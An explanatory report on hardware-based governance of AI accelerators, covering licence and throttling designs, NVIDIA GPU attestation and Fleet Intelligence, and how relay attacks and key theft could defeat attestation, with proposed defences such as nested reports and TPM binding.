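When the allowance runs out, the throttle limits the chip's performance. A RAND proposal, which Ansari summarises, would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. This would effectively be a shutdown for the owner of a few chips, but an owner of 100,000 would still have the computing power of 1,000 at full speed.

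Engineers have begun to study how to slow a chip. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 with small added circuits that restrict its on-chip memory. The most effective circuit cut performance by about 80%, leaving the chip twenty times as fast as RAND's version allows. Slowing access to one memory cache slowed a model when it was writing an answer but hardly affected it when it was reading the question, while reducing cache size mainly slowed reading. The simulations covered inference, so they do not show how much these circuits would slow training.

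Intel has already sold chips with a licence check. Its On Demand scheme let owners of fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors pay to unlock certain features. O'Gara and colleagues cite it as a deployed example, but Intel seems to have given it up. TechSpot reported that the company archived the supporting software in November 2025 and no longer plans to maintain it. On Demand is also missing from the newer Xeon 6, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, which suggests unpopularity as the likely reason. The scheme shows that a manufacturer can build licence checks into a commercial processor, but it is much weaker evidence for offline licensing. A Xeon without a licence lost only optional features, so its owner had little reason to attack the hardware.

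### Very short licences

The newest variant uses a much shorter licence. In *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a chip receives a signed "execution lease" each time it passes a location check over a mobile network. The chip stops computing when the lease expires and resumes after the next successful check. An earlier design by other researchers permanently erased a key in the chip after one failed check. Rajaraman and colleagues rejected this because their check wrongly fails about one honest reply in 1,000, so every honest chip would eventually lose its key.

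Even a temporary stop could disrupt a large cluster. If 1,000 legitimate chips each have a 0.1% chance of failing a round, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Chips that are training one model usually have to stay synchronized, so one stopped chip can hold up the others. A lease that lasts for several rounds would prevent most of these interruptions, because a chip that failed once could pass the next check before its lease ran out, but it would also let a diverted chip run for longer. Rajaraman and colleagues leave the length of the lease to the system's operator, and they simulated only one device per mobile cell.

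### Thousands of checks on one chip

Firmware licensing relies on one check in one place. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small licence-checking circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls a minor but necessary function, such as a switch that sends data left or right. If a block has no allowance, its function stops and the chip's results are wrong. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits packed around them.

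Each block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to the issuer. The issuer signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and increases its allowance. The block then subtracts one for every operation it permits. Petrie chose a design that stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

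The blocks don't need to store old licences, because each licence is valid for only one nonce. With 128 random bits, repeats are extremely unlikely. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block a day for five years, the issuer would sign about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new nonce matched any of the old ones would be around 1 in 10^25, provided the bits were truly random. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in case an attacker interferes with one.

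The blocks are also small. The signature circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million transistors, adding 0.5% to the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, as Petrie says. They would add the same percentage to the chip's area only if they were packed as densely as the rest of the chip. The figure also leaves out the wiring that carries nonces and licences to and from the blocks.

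Licensing would require more communication than Petrie's estimate of roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces, which fits a chip with about 1,000 blocks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would send out 160 kilobytes of random-looking data for every round of licences. This is a tiny amount for a network, but Petrie notes that operators of isolated data centres may worry that the data could carry secrets out.

Ansari compares the distributed blocks with two other designs. One puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, between the AI chip and everything it communicates with. A single enclosure is easier to protect than circuits spread over a whole chip, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much sending all the chip's data through it would reduce performance. The other design reuses the performance counters that GPUs already contain. It would be the cheapest,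 but Ansari considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can reach the counters and Nvidia designed them for finding faults in software. Ansari would use the counters for cooperative companies under domestic regulation, and the enclosed processor for international agreements.

### What a budget and an expiry date limit

A licence can contain a budget, an expiry date or both. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) uses both in a proposal to let the people affected by an AI agent decide how much computation it may use.

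Suppose a company wants to run 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so one chip performs about 1.04 × 10^21 operations and all 1,000 perform about 1.04 × 10^24. The issuer signs one licence per chip, each with a budget of 1.04 × 10^21 operations and an expiry date 30 days away.

If the company finds a way to run the chips twice as fast, the budget runs out after 15 days. If the chips run at half the expected speed, the licences expire with half the budget unused. The budget caps the amount of work, and the expiry date prevents the company from saving unused budget for later.

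Petrie's firmware licence has no expiry date, so owners can stockpile licences and keep working after the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before granting new ones. An expiry date would be simpler, but it requires a clock that the owner cannot turn back, while a usage budget needs only a reliable counter.

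According to Ansari, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At its monthly total, the company would pass that threshold in its tenth month, so an issuer could keep it below the threshold by refusing to renew the licences after the ninth. This would fail if the company also rented chips from a cloud provider or shared the training with a partner, because each budget limits a single chip, while the threshold covers all the operations used to train a model.

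Refusing the renewal might also punish a company that had trained nothing. A model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or fragment of a word, that it produces. A model with 100 billion weights could therefore use 10^24 operations to produce about five trillion tokens for customers. The meter would show the same total as for a month of training. The total also wouldn't show whether a model was for forecasting the weather or writing malicious software.

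More meters would help only a little. O'Gara and colleagues list heavy traffic between chips as a sign of both distributed training and distributed inference. Chandra and colleagues distinguish facts that hardware can attest to, such as the amount of computation, from findings of harm, which people have to make and others can challenge. Petrie suggests that later versions of the security blocks could permit only particular models or approved tasks. That would come closer to regulating purpose, but someone would still have to decide which ones to approve.

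### Which weaknesses of Windows XP remain

Accelerator licences would improve on the XP reply because they have room for a full-length signature, and that signature does not have to stay secure for as long. Petrie's calculations assume that a chip is in service for five years, whereas Windows XP was still in use more than twenty years after its release. Quantum computers could eventually break the signature methods in common use, so Petrie would give some of the blocks a method designed to resist quantum attacks.

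Moving the licence check from the owner's software into firmware only partly fixes the weakness of a software check. In Petrie's 2024 design, the firmware contains the regulator's public key, and the manufacturer signs the firmware. Anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing key could approve firmware with a different public key or no licence check. The scheme therefore has two secret signing keys to protect, where XP activation had one. Genuine firmware with a flaw is also dangerous, because a chip that has not been updated can keep using it. Checking licences in silicon avoids relying on firmware, but it makes mistakes permanent, and a faulty circuit could stop a legitimate owner from using the chip.

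Identifying the chip is still a problem. The security blocks hold no secret, so an attacker who examines one finds nothing to steal, but a block also cannot prove which chip it belongs to. A nonce identifies a request but not where it came from. The issuer can limit how many chips run by limiting how many licences it signs, but it also needs attestation to know which chips they are.

Protecting the signing key matters more here than it did for Microsoft. An expiry date limits the damage from one misdirected licence, but somebody who steals the key can keep issuing new ones. In Petrie's distributed design, the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit so that nobody can replace it. This also prevents its replacement after a theft, so the chips would accept the thief's licences for the rest of their working lives. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, and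 a quorum, in which several independent parties have to cooperate to sign. If any two of three regulators can sign together, a thief needs two keys, and the regulators can still issue licences if one key is lost. Losing all the keys would permanently disable the chips, so the regulators need backups, which also have to be protected from theft.

The volume of signing makes this harder. With a million chips, 10,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block each day, the issuer would have to produce about 230,000 signatures per second. A key used this often cannot be kept in a vault that officials open only occasionally. Designers might find a way to cover many blocks with one signature, but Petrie's paper does not include such a method.

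Large customers would probably ask for exemptions, as they did with Windows. A cloud company with 100,000 accelerators has the same objection to individual licences as a company with 5,000 PCs, and has more money at stake if a licence arrives late. An issuer could grant it longer licences or automatic approval, but each concession would reduce what the issuer can observe about the companies that own most of the chips.

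Older chips are already the largest exemption, because they have no licence check. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) limit their analysis of treaty enforcement to AI accelerators, excluding general-purpose and older chips without built-in security, as well as consumer GPUs. They suggest that equipment outside the chip, such as power and network monitors, might cover some of this gap, but leave open whether it could cover every case. They also cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

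New chips would gradually outnumber the exempt ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had a licence check, the exempt chips would provide half of the total after ten months and an eighth after 30. This would help a regulator concerned with the largest training runs, which need the most chips, but it would help much less with smaller runs. The company in the example needed only 1,000 accelerators, and the number of exempt chips falls only as they wear out or their owners scrap them.

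### How close the designs are to use

None of these designs restricts a working AI accelerator today. In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware-only prototype would take three months, a more robust version six months, and deployment a year at best. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. The estimate assumed that a manufacturer would decide to do the work, so the absence of offline licensing from current hardware more than two years later does not show that Petrie misjudged the engineering.

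| Design | Where the check takes place | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licence (Petrie, 2024) | Signed firmware on an existing chip | Written design; not in current hardware |
| Security module (CNAS) | A dedicated, hardened part of the chip | Some components exist; the hardware security needs development |
| Guarantee processor (Ansari) | A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Needs research and development |
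| Distributed blocks (Petrie, 2025) | Thousands of circuits across the chip | Circuit-level design; needs research and development |
| Execution leases (Rajaraman and colleagues) | A circuit packaged with the chip and a 5G radio | Timing simulated; hardware not built |
| Throttling circuits (Ma and Forzani) | The chip's memory system | Simulated for inference |

Part of the delay is technical. Governments can already require companies to register large training runs, since that needs only a law and a reporting form. Enforcing the same rule in hardware is much further off. Ansari cites another survey that found no working prototypes of on-chip metering, and Ma and Forzani describe hardware enforcement as largely policy proposals.

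Manufacturers also have no legal duty to build any of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes offline licensing as a "pause button" for AI development that chipmakers would probably add only under regulation or a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten found firmware-based licensing in three of the eight treaty proposals they compared, and off-switches in four. In the United States, the pending Chip Security Act calls for location checks through inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A manufacturer could use any of those methods without building a chip that stops when its licence runs out.

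## How an AI accelerator proves its identity

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can be identified by a secret key, whereas Windows XP activation identified hardware by a description of it. The GPUs do this through attestation, in which the GPU signs a report about itself and the verifier traces the signature back to NVIDIA. However, no AI accelerator yet stops working when a licence runs out.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM and Ohio State University give a detailed public account of the H100, a GPU from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. They intercepted messages between the GPU and its driver and compared them with NVIDIA's patents and open-source code. Newer GPUs may differ in the details. In Blackwell, the next generation, NVIDIA appears to have moved some start-up work from one processor inside the GPU to another.

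### Two keys and five certificates

An H100 leaves the factory with a private device key burned into fuses on the chip. NVIDIA calls this the device identity key. Each GPU has a different key, nobody can change it, and only a security processor inside the GPU can read it.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, which it creates when it starts. The first code to run sits in read-only memory, where the owner cannot alter it. The GPU then loads its next layer of firmware, checks NVIDIA's signature on it, and measures it by hashing it. It mixes the measurements with its fused secret to produce the attestation key, and signs a certificate for that key with the device key.

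The attestation key depends on this firmware, so the GPU derives a new key when the firmware changes. If a flaw in an old version exposed the attestation key, the owner can install the fix and get a different one. The certificate for the exposed key still contains the old firmware's identifier. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the items in an attestation result, includes a check that the identifier in the certificate matches the report. A verifier can therefore reject the old firmware and still trust the chip. An exposed device key would be much worse, since nobody can replace a key burned into fuses.

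Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. The device key signs the attestation certificate, which covers the attestation key. An NVIDIA provisioning authority signs the device identity certificate, which covers the device key. The other three certificates are for that authority, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root key, which signs its own certificate because no higher key exists.

NVIDIA has separate provisioning authorities for each factory that makes its network switches. If it does the same for GPUs, a thief who stole one factory's signing key could certify fakes only in that factory's name. NVIDIA could then revoke that authority alone, but the genuine chips it had certified would also lose their ability to prove their identity.

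The verifier gets the attestation and device identity certificates from the GPU and the other three from NVIDIA's driver. It discards the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, because a tampered driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain.

### The verifier's checks

In confidential computing, the verifier can be a program in a confidential virtual machine. The server's main processor encrypts this machine's memory to keep the operator out. According to *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), attestation begins when the program sends the GPU a nonce. Intel (2026), which runs its own verification service, uses 32-byte nonces, twice as long as those in Petrie's security blocks.

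The GPU puts the nonce in its report, adds 64 records and signs the result with the attestation key. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The report also includes the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.

The verifier checks that the certificates lead to NVIDIA's root, that the signature is valid and that the nonce is the one it sent. If all three checks pass, a certified key signed the report after the verifier asked for it. The accelerator could still be running the wrong firmware, so the verifier also needs reference values to check the firmware against.

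NVIDIA publishes the permitted hashes for each version of the driver and the VBIOS in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The verifier downloads the files for the versions named in the report, checks their signatures and compares the hashes. The GPU fails if even one hash does not match. With the one-digit hash of the toy licence, a manifest might permit a 4 where the GPU reports a 5. The verifier would know which record was wrong, but could not tell from the 5 what had changed.

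A match shows that the GPU has loaded firmware NVIDIA released, which may still contain flaws. NVIDIA can revoke a version, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* requires users of a revoked driver or VBIOS to switch to another.

The verifier must also check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the GPU's own certificates. In Intel's sample attestation result, the certificates for the reference values expire in 2027, but those of the Blackwell GPU expire on 31 December 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to withdraw the GPU's identity.

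NVIDIA runs the online services behind all of these checks. One supplies the manifests, and another, described in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, reports whether a device's certificate has been revoked. A third, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, performs the whole comparison and returns a signed result. Customers can instead run a verifier on their own equipment, which is the default for the command-line tool described in NVIDIA's *Introduction*, but they still normally get the manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA.

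If every check passes, the customer can switch the GPU into the state in which it accepts confidential work.

### Fleet Intelligence

On Hopper GPUs, attestation is part of confidential-computing mode, which also requires a CPU with matching features and slows the work down. Schambach and colleagues ran a small language model on an H200 and found that confidential computing increased the time between tokens by 35% to 74%. The slowdown shrank as the server handled more requests at once. An operator that uses its own GPUs for its own work has no customer data to protect from itself, so it has little reason to accept the slowdown.

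NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that became generally available in 2026, can attest GPUs outside confidential-computing mode. The customer installs an agent, a small program whose source code NVIDIA publishes, on each server. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to NVIDIA, and it cannot change the server's settings. Once a day or on demand, it also collects signed measurements from the GPUs and forwards them to the Remote Attestation Service. The customer sees the results on a dashboard.

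These integrity checks cover fewer GPUs than the monitoring does. According to NVIDIA's *DEB Installation* page, they require Blackwell or a newer generation (currently Vera Rubin) and apply to machines that are not in confidential-computing mode. The agent also runs on Hopper servers, but without attestation, so the owner of an H100 who wants it attested has to use confidential computing instead. This gap is important for export enforcement because the smuggling scheme to which Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty involved H100s and H200s, both Hopper models.

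When NVIDIA first described Fleet Intelligence in 2025, it called the service opt-in and said that its GPUs had no tracking hardware or kill switches. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States, to help combat smuggling.

Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the Commerce Department had issued new export rules earlier that month, requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. An executive at a reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that the reseller would adopt the tool if this helped its customers get approval.

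NVIDIA says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, some of which may be Hopper models. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide.

Customers can also download an inventory report signed by NVIDIA and give it to an auditor. According to NVIDIA's *Reports* page, a valid signature proves that Fleet Intelligence produced the file and that nobody has altered it since. But some of the information in the file is more reliable than the rest. The integrity result depends on a signature from the GPU, while the "compute zone", which usually stands for a site, is an optional label the customer enters when NVIDIA enrols a machine. According to NVIDIA, the inventory shows whatever label the agent sends, or "Unassigned" if it sends none. If a signed report lists a GPU under "Singapore", the auditor knows only that the customer's agent sent that label.

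### Attestation compared with the Installation ID

Windows XP's Installation ID and a GPU's attestation report both describe hardware to somebody who cannot see it.

| | Installation ID (Windows XP) | Attestation (NVIDIA GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| What the machine sends | Product ID and eight-byte hardware hash | Nonce, 64 measurements, driver and VBIOS versions, signature and certificates |
| Who vouches for it | Nobody; the PC describes itself | NVIDIA certifies the device key, which certifies the key that signs |
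| Whether an old message can pass as new | Possibly; Microsoft sends no challenge that would prove it fresh | No, if the verifier never repeats a nonce |
| How precisely it identifies the device | Ten short values, which other PCs may share | One device key per GPU |
| What happens when hardware changes | Windows tolerates several changes, then requires reactivation | A replacement GPU has a new identity; changing other parts of the server does not affect the GPU's key |
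| Whether failure stops the machine | It locks Windows, but the PC can run other software | Not by itself; the customer or other software decides what to do |

Most of the million identical PCs in the earlier example would share a hardware hash with another PC, but a million GPUs would each have a different key. The keys are also more dependable than the serial numbers in an inventory. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes mention a bug, since fixed, that produced duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. An auditor who counted serial numbers could have missed chips that a count of device keys would have included.

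Like the serial number, the key stays with the GPU when a technician moves it to another server. This helps an inspector follow one chip through repairs and resale, but the GPU's report looks the same after an illegal move as after a legal one.

In return, customers lose the privacy that Windows XP's shortened hashes provided. According to the privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Remote Attestation Service, the service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, and NVIDIA deletes them when it no longer needs them to run or secure the service or to troubleshoot. A household might reasonably object to this, and a government that considers its computing capacity secret probably would too. A company that rents out thousands of export-controlled chips has a weaker case for objecting.

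### What a valid attestation shows

A valid attestation shows that a genuine key signed these measurements in response to this nonce, and that the measurements match values NVIDIA approved. To conclude that a genuine GPU responded, the verifier must also assume that the key never left the chip. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the package to probe the connections inside, so the design is not meant to withstand every attempt to extract the key.

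The result for each GPU includes its model, its unique ID, whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. The fields NVIDIA lists don't include the GPU's location, its owner or what it is being used for.

NVIDIA describes Fleet Intelligence as a way to verify location as well as identity. The evidence of location has to come from outside the attestation result, such as from the zone label or the connection's IP address, because a GPU in Texas and one in Shenzhen would produce equally valid reports. A server that receives a nonce might also pass it on to a GPU somewhere else.

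Ownership is just as hard to establish. The certificates connect a chip to its manufacturer and do not change when somebody sells the chip. NVIDIA could look up the original buyer in its sales records, but those records will be wrong if the buyer was a shell company or gave false information about the customer.

The 64 measurements cover the GPU's firmware and configuration, so they do not identify the program it is running or the program's purpose. Other software can supply part of that information. Schambach and colleagues' system, ENCLAVEX, adds a component to the operating system of a confidential virtual machine. The component hashes the AI program while it runs, and a separate service compares the hash with a list of approved programs before releasing any secrets. This could show a verifier which program is running, but the same training program can produce a model for reading X-rays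 or one for recognising faces in a crowd, depending on the data.

Chips that never report are the most serious gap when counting accelerators. Suppose a company bought 1,000 GPUs and 990 pass attestation. The other ten might be broken, in storage, on a network without internet access or in another country. The verifier can detect that ten are missing only if it has a purchase record to compare with the results. A company that never installs the agent does not appear in Fleet Intelligence.

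Fleet Intelligence records when each machine was last seen. A setting, off by default, removes machines from the live inventory after they have been offline for a chosen period. The service logs these removals, and the machines still appear in reports. That log would be a good place for an inspector to start looking for diverted GPUs.

An accelerator can also miss a check because of an outage on the verifier's side. If NVIDIA's attestation service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result for any request that relies on it. A regulator that penalised every missed daily check would sometimes penalise companies for outages they did not cause. A short grace period would avoid this, but it would also give smugglers a few more days.

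### Dependence on the manufacturer

NVIDIA is the root of trust, meaning that every later check depends on its honesty and competence. It has to keep device keys secret during manufacture, certify only real chips, protect its signing keys, publish correct reference values and report revocations truthfully. If it failed at any of these, an attestation could pass every check and still be misleading. For example, someone who stole one of NVIDIA's certification keys could pass off ordinary software as a GPU, which would make any count of chips unreliable.

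Outsiders have few ways to check NVIDIA's work because most of the system is closed. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two processors inside the GPU performs the attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents named different ones. They did not think the difference affected security. They were more concerned about the GPU's control registers, small memory locations that configure its behaviour. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU hides most of these from the server's operator, but 1,042 of about 4.2 million positions still returned a value. Gu and colleagues asked NVIDIA to explain what these do and why they have to stay exposed.

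A second verifier only slightly reduces this dependence. Intel's service checks evidence from Intel processors itself but normally forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. It can also check that evidence with a local verifier, which still relies on NVIDIA for the reference values and revocation status. Intel could then catch a mistake in NVIDIA's comparison, but it would repeat any mistake in the reference values.

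A data-centre owner or a regulator might prefer to issue identity certificates itself. NVIDIA does not support attestation certificates from other issuers for the separate security chips that some of its equipment uses to check firmware at start-up. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware, is drafting a standard procedure for issuing identity certificates to devices. The draft leaves revocation and most of attestation to other standards.

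The existing message that a device uses to request a certificate is signed only with the new key. The signature shows that somebody holds the key, but not that the key is inside a genuine chip. An outside issuer would therefore need other evidence, such as the manufacturer's certificate or confirmation from an inspector who had handled the chip.

Open designs, such as Caliptra and OpenTitan, also exist for the circuit that acts as the root of trust. Outsiders can search these designs for mistakes and back doors, which they cannot do with most of NVIDIA's system. A buyer would still need evidence that the factory built the published design without changing it, and somebody would have to certify the key in each chip.

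## Making sure the right machine answered

An attestation can pass every check and still come from the wrong machine. The signature shows that a genuine device answered, but the verifier usually needs an answer from one particular device, such as the server a customer is about to send data to, or a GPU that a company says is in its Singapore data centre.

### A relay between two machines

Suppose a verifier wants to check that server A contains an approved GPU. Server A has none, but its owner also controls server B, in another country, which has one. The verifier sends A the nonce 581. A forwards it to B, B's GPU signs a report containing 581, and A passes the report back. The certificates trace back to NVIDIA, the signature is valid and the nonce is correct, so the verifier wrongly concludes that the approved GPU is in A.

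This is a relay, known in the research literature as a cuckoo attack. The nonce shows that the answer is fresh, because B's GPU could not have signed 581 before the verifier chose it. But it doesn't limit how far the question travelled before a GPU signed it. If the verifier will wait a few seconds, B could be anywhere on Earth.

B's GPU is also working correctly, and it cannot detect that somebody is using its answer to deceive. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, point out that it is easy to verify that some secure component performed a task but hard to tell whether it was the one inside a given device. In one of their examples, the host of a confidential meeting asks each guest's phone for a protected log showing that its microphone is off. A guest who is secretly recording can supply the log from an accomplice's phone. Connecting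 the guest's phone by cable doesn't help, because software on it can still forward the host's request over another connection.

A virtual machine with made-up hardware identifiers, as in the Windows XP case, gives the issuer a false description. In a relay, the report is entirely true, but the verifier is wrong about which machine it describes. Researchers call this error misbinding, and *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) identifies the cuckoo attack as the closest earlier work on it. Examining the report more closely will not reveal the relay, so the verifier needs something else that ties the report to the machine.

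How much a relay matters depends on what the verifier wants. A customer with secret data can require the report to include a public key for the encrypted connection. Only the attested machine, B, has the matching private key, so A can forward the data to B but cannot read it. The data is then protected, even though it is processed somewhere the customer did not expect. The key does not help an inspector who is counting GPUs in Singapore, because the attested GPU is still in another country.

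### The host between the processor and the GPU

Virtualisation makes the problem harder because a confidential AI workload depends on two chips that attest separately. The server's main processor isolates the virtual machine, and the GPU does most of the arithmetic. Recent Intel processors isolate the virtual machine with a feature called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and produce a signed report called a quote. The operator controls the host, which carries messages between the virtual machine, the processor and the GPU.

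A valid quote and a valid GPU report give a verifier evidence that the processor and the GPU are genuine, but the two could still be in different buildings.

In NVIDIA's design, attestation depends mainly on the CPU, which *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, calls the "attestation trust anchor". The GPU and the virtual machine encrypt the traffic between them, and according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the encryption keys only after the attestation chain validates. Software inside the virtual machine is therefore well placed to check which GPU it is using. An outside verifier has to rely on that software and on the CPU's report that the software is the approved version.

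In 2025, academic researchers with physical access to servers obtained processor attestation keys and undermined GPU attestation that relied on them, as SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reported. Their equipment cost less than $1,000. Intel and AMD both responded that their products are not meant to withstand attacks requiring physical access, and Intel said in its notice about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the findings do not change this position.

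### Putting the GPU's report inside the processor's

The most direct way to connect the two reports is to have the processor sign the GPU's report. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that does this. Manifold Labs rents out GPUs in strangers' servers, and each server runs a confidential virtual machine that the company prepared.

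A check begins when a validator, one of several independent parties in the network, sends the virtual machine a nonce. Software in the virtual machine collects a signed report showing that the attached GPUs are genuine and in confidential-computing mode. It places this report and details of the server in the "user data" field of the processor's quote, and includes the nonce in the data it sends for signing. The validator forwards the signed quote to the company's key service. The service has Intel check the quote, compares the measurements with those of the approved virtual machine, and checks the GPU report. A server that fails any of these checks gets no work.

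*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of the user-data field as 64 bytes, which is much too small for a GPU report with 64 measurements. The field presumably holds a hash of the report, and the report itself is sent alongside. This works just as well, because if the host substituted a report from another server, its hash would not match the one in the signed quote.

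The processor signs the GPU report without inspecting it, so its signature establishes only that particular software, running in an isolated virtual machine, supplied the report. Because the approved software collects reports only from its own GPUs, the verifier concludes that the GPU is attached to the same server. If the verifier did not compare measurements, other software could supply a report from a GPU in a different server.

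The service repeats the check about every 72 minutes. It also ties each virtual machine to the internet address it used when it first passed. If the address changes, even for an innocent reason, the owner permanently loses access to that virtual machine and has to request a new one. This tie is weaker than the signatures because an address identifies a network connection, which several servers may share.

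Patidar and colleagues say the service is in production, but they report no timings and no trials against a dishonest owner. They also assume that an owner with full physical control of the server cannot forge an attestation, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 research. Nesting is only as secure as the outer signature, so an owner who obtained the processor's key could lie about the GPU.

Census Labs tested combined attestation in 2025 on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. The core procedure worked as expected. Its concerns included firmware that outsiders could not verify and a signing process that concentrated trust in the vendors.

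Two programs on one processor can confirm more simply that they are on the same machine. In *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), each program runs in its own isolated area and asks the processor for a key. They receive the same key only if they are on the same machine and the same developer signed them, so one program can use the key to reject evidence from a different machine. Sasaki and colleagues checked the protocol with a formal proof tool and built a prototype. Their design assumes that nobody alters the core of the operating system after start-up. It cannot be extended directly to a GPU, because a GPU is a separate chip and cannot derive the processor's key.

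### Tying a virtual machine to a provider's server

Rezabek and colleagues start from the problem of physical access. If a customer cannot rely on the processor to withstand attacks by its owner, they suggest, the customer should at least be able to confirm that the owner is a known cloud company. Such a company would lose more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers.

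Their design, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), adds a second signer. Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores keys and records hashes of the software the server loads. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own data centres. The verifier also needs evidence that the TPM and the confidential virtual machine are in the same server. Otherwise, a dishonest host could run the virtual machine on its own hardware and fetch the TPM's evidence from a real data centre, which Rezabek and colleagues call a "mix-and-match" attack.

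In the stronger version of the design, a tenant rents a whole server and installs its own host software, which the verifier does not trust. The procedure has four steps:

1. When the server starts, the processor measures the host software and records the hashes in the TPM. The host software includes a virtual TPM, a program that provides TPM functions to virtual machines.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the server remains in the measured state. The physical TPM signs a hash of the matching public key.
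3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the same public key in its quote.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and receives the quote and the TPM evidence. It traces one to Intel and the other to the cloud company, then checks that the key hashes match and that the two sets of measurements agree.

Evidence from a TPM in another server would come with a different key, so its hash would not match. Matching measurements would not be enough by themselves, because two servers with the same software produce the same values, just as identical PCs shared most of their Windows XP hardware hash. The cloud company's certificate identifies the specific TPM.

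In a simpler version for ordinary cloud customers, the cloud company runs the host software and the virtual TPM. The link between the two reports then depends more on the company's honesty and less on the hardware.

Customers may not want to reveal all of this evidence, since the TPM's certificate often identifies the cloud region. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that the virtual machine could compare the reports itself and release only a yes or no.

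They timed the individual operations, running each 500 times:

| Operation | Cloud company runs the host | Tenant rents the whole server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM evidence | 0.3 s (virtual TPM) | 0.55 s (physical TPM) |
| Processor's quote | 0.05 s | 1.1 s |
| Comparing measurements | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Sum | 0.55 s | 1.85 s |

Rezabek and colleagues give a total of about 0.6 seconds, which fits the first column. The version with stronger protection would take about three times as long. This would drop to 1.3 seconds if the server produced both pieces of evidence at the same time. None of these delays would matter much to a customer who checks once per connection.

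Rezabek and colleagues measured DCEA's speed in experiments, but they rely on a mathematical proof for the claim that it stops relays. The proof assumes that the attacker never touches the hardware, that the cloud company issues certificates correctly and that the chips work as specified. Of the five cloud companies they compared, only Google offered what both versions of DCEA need. AMD's processors lacked a necessary kind of measurement, and suitable Arm hardware was not yet on sale. Phala, which runs a confidential-computing platform, documents a system that similarly combines TDX with Google's virtual TPM.

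DCEA also leaves out the GPU. To cover it, a verifier would have to combine DCEA with a nested GPU report. The cloud company would then vouch for the server, the server's processor would attest to the virtual machine, and the software in the virtual machine would attest to the GPU. Nobody has published a test of that whole chain.

### An organisation's signature on its own chips

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) removes the TPM from the procedure. (Trusted execution environment, or TEE, is another name for this kind of hardware isolation.) Major processors with confidential computing already have a unique chip ID, which appears in their signed reports or in the manufacturer's certificates, so an organisation can vouch for a machine by signing its chip ID.

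To register a machine, the organisation checks the manufacturer's signature on the attestation evidence, reads the chip ID, and issues its own certificate containing that ID. A verifier later performs ordinary attestation, checks the organisation's certificate, and compares the chip ID in the certificate with the one in the new evidence.

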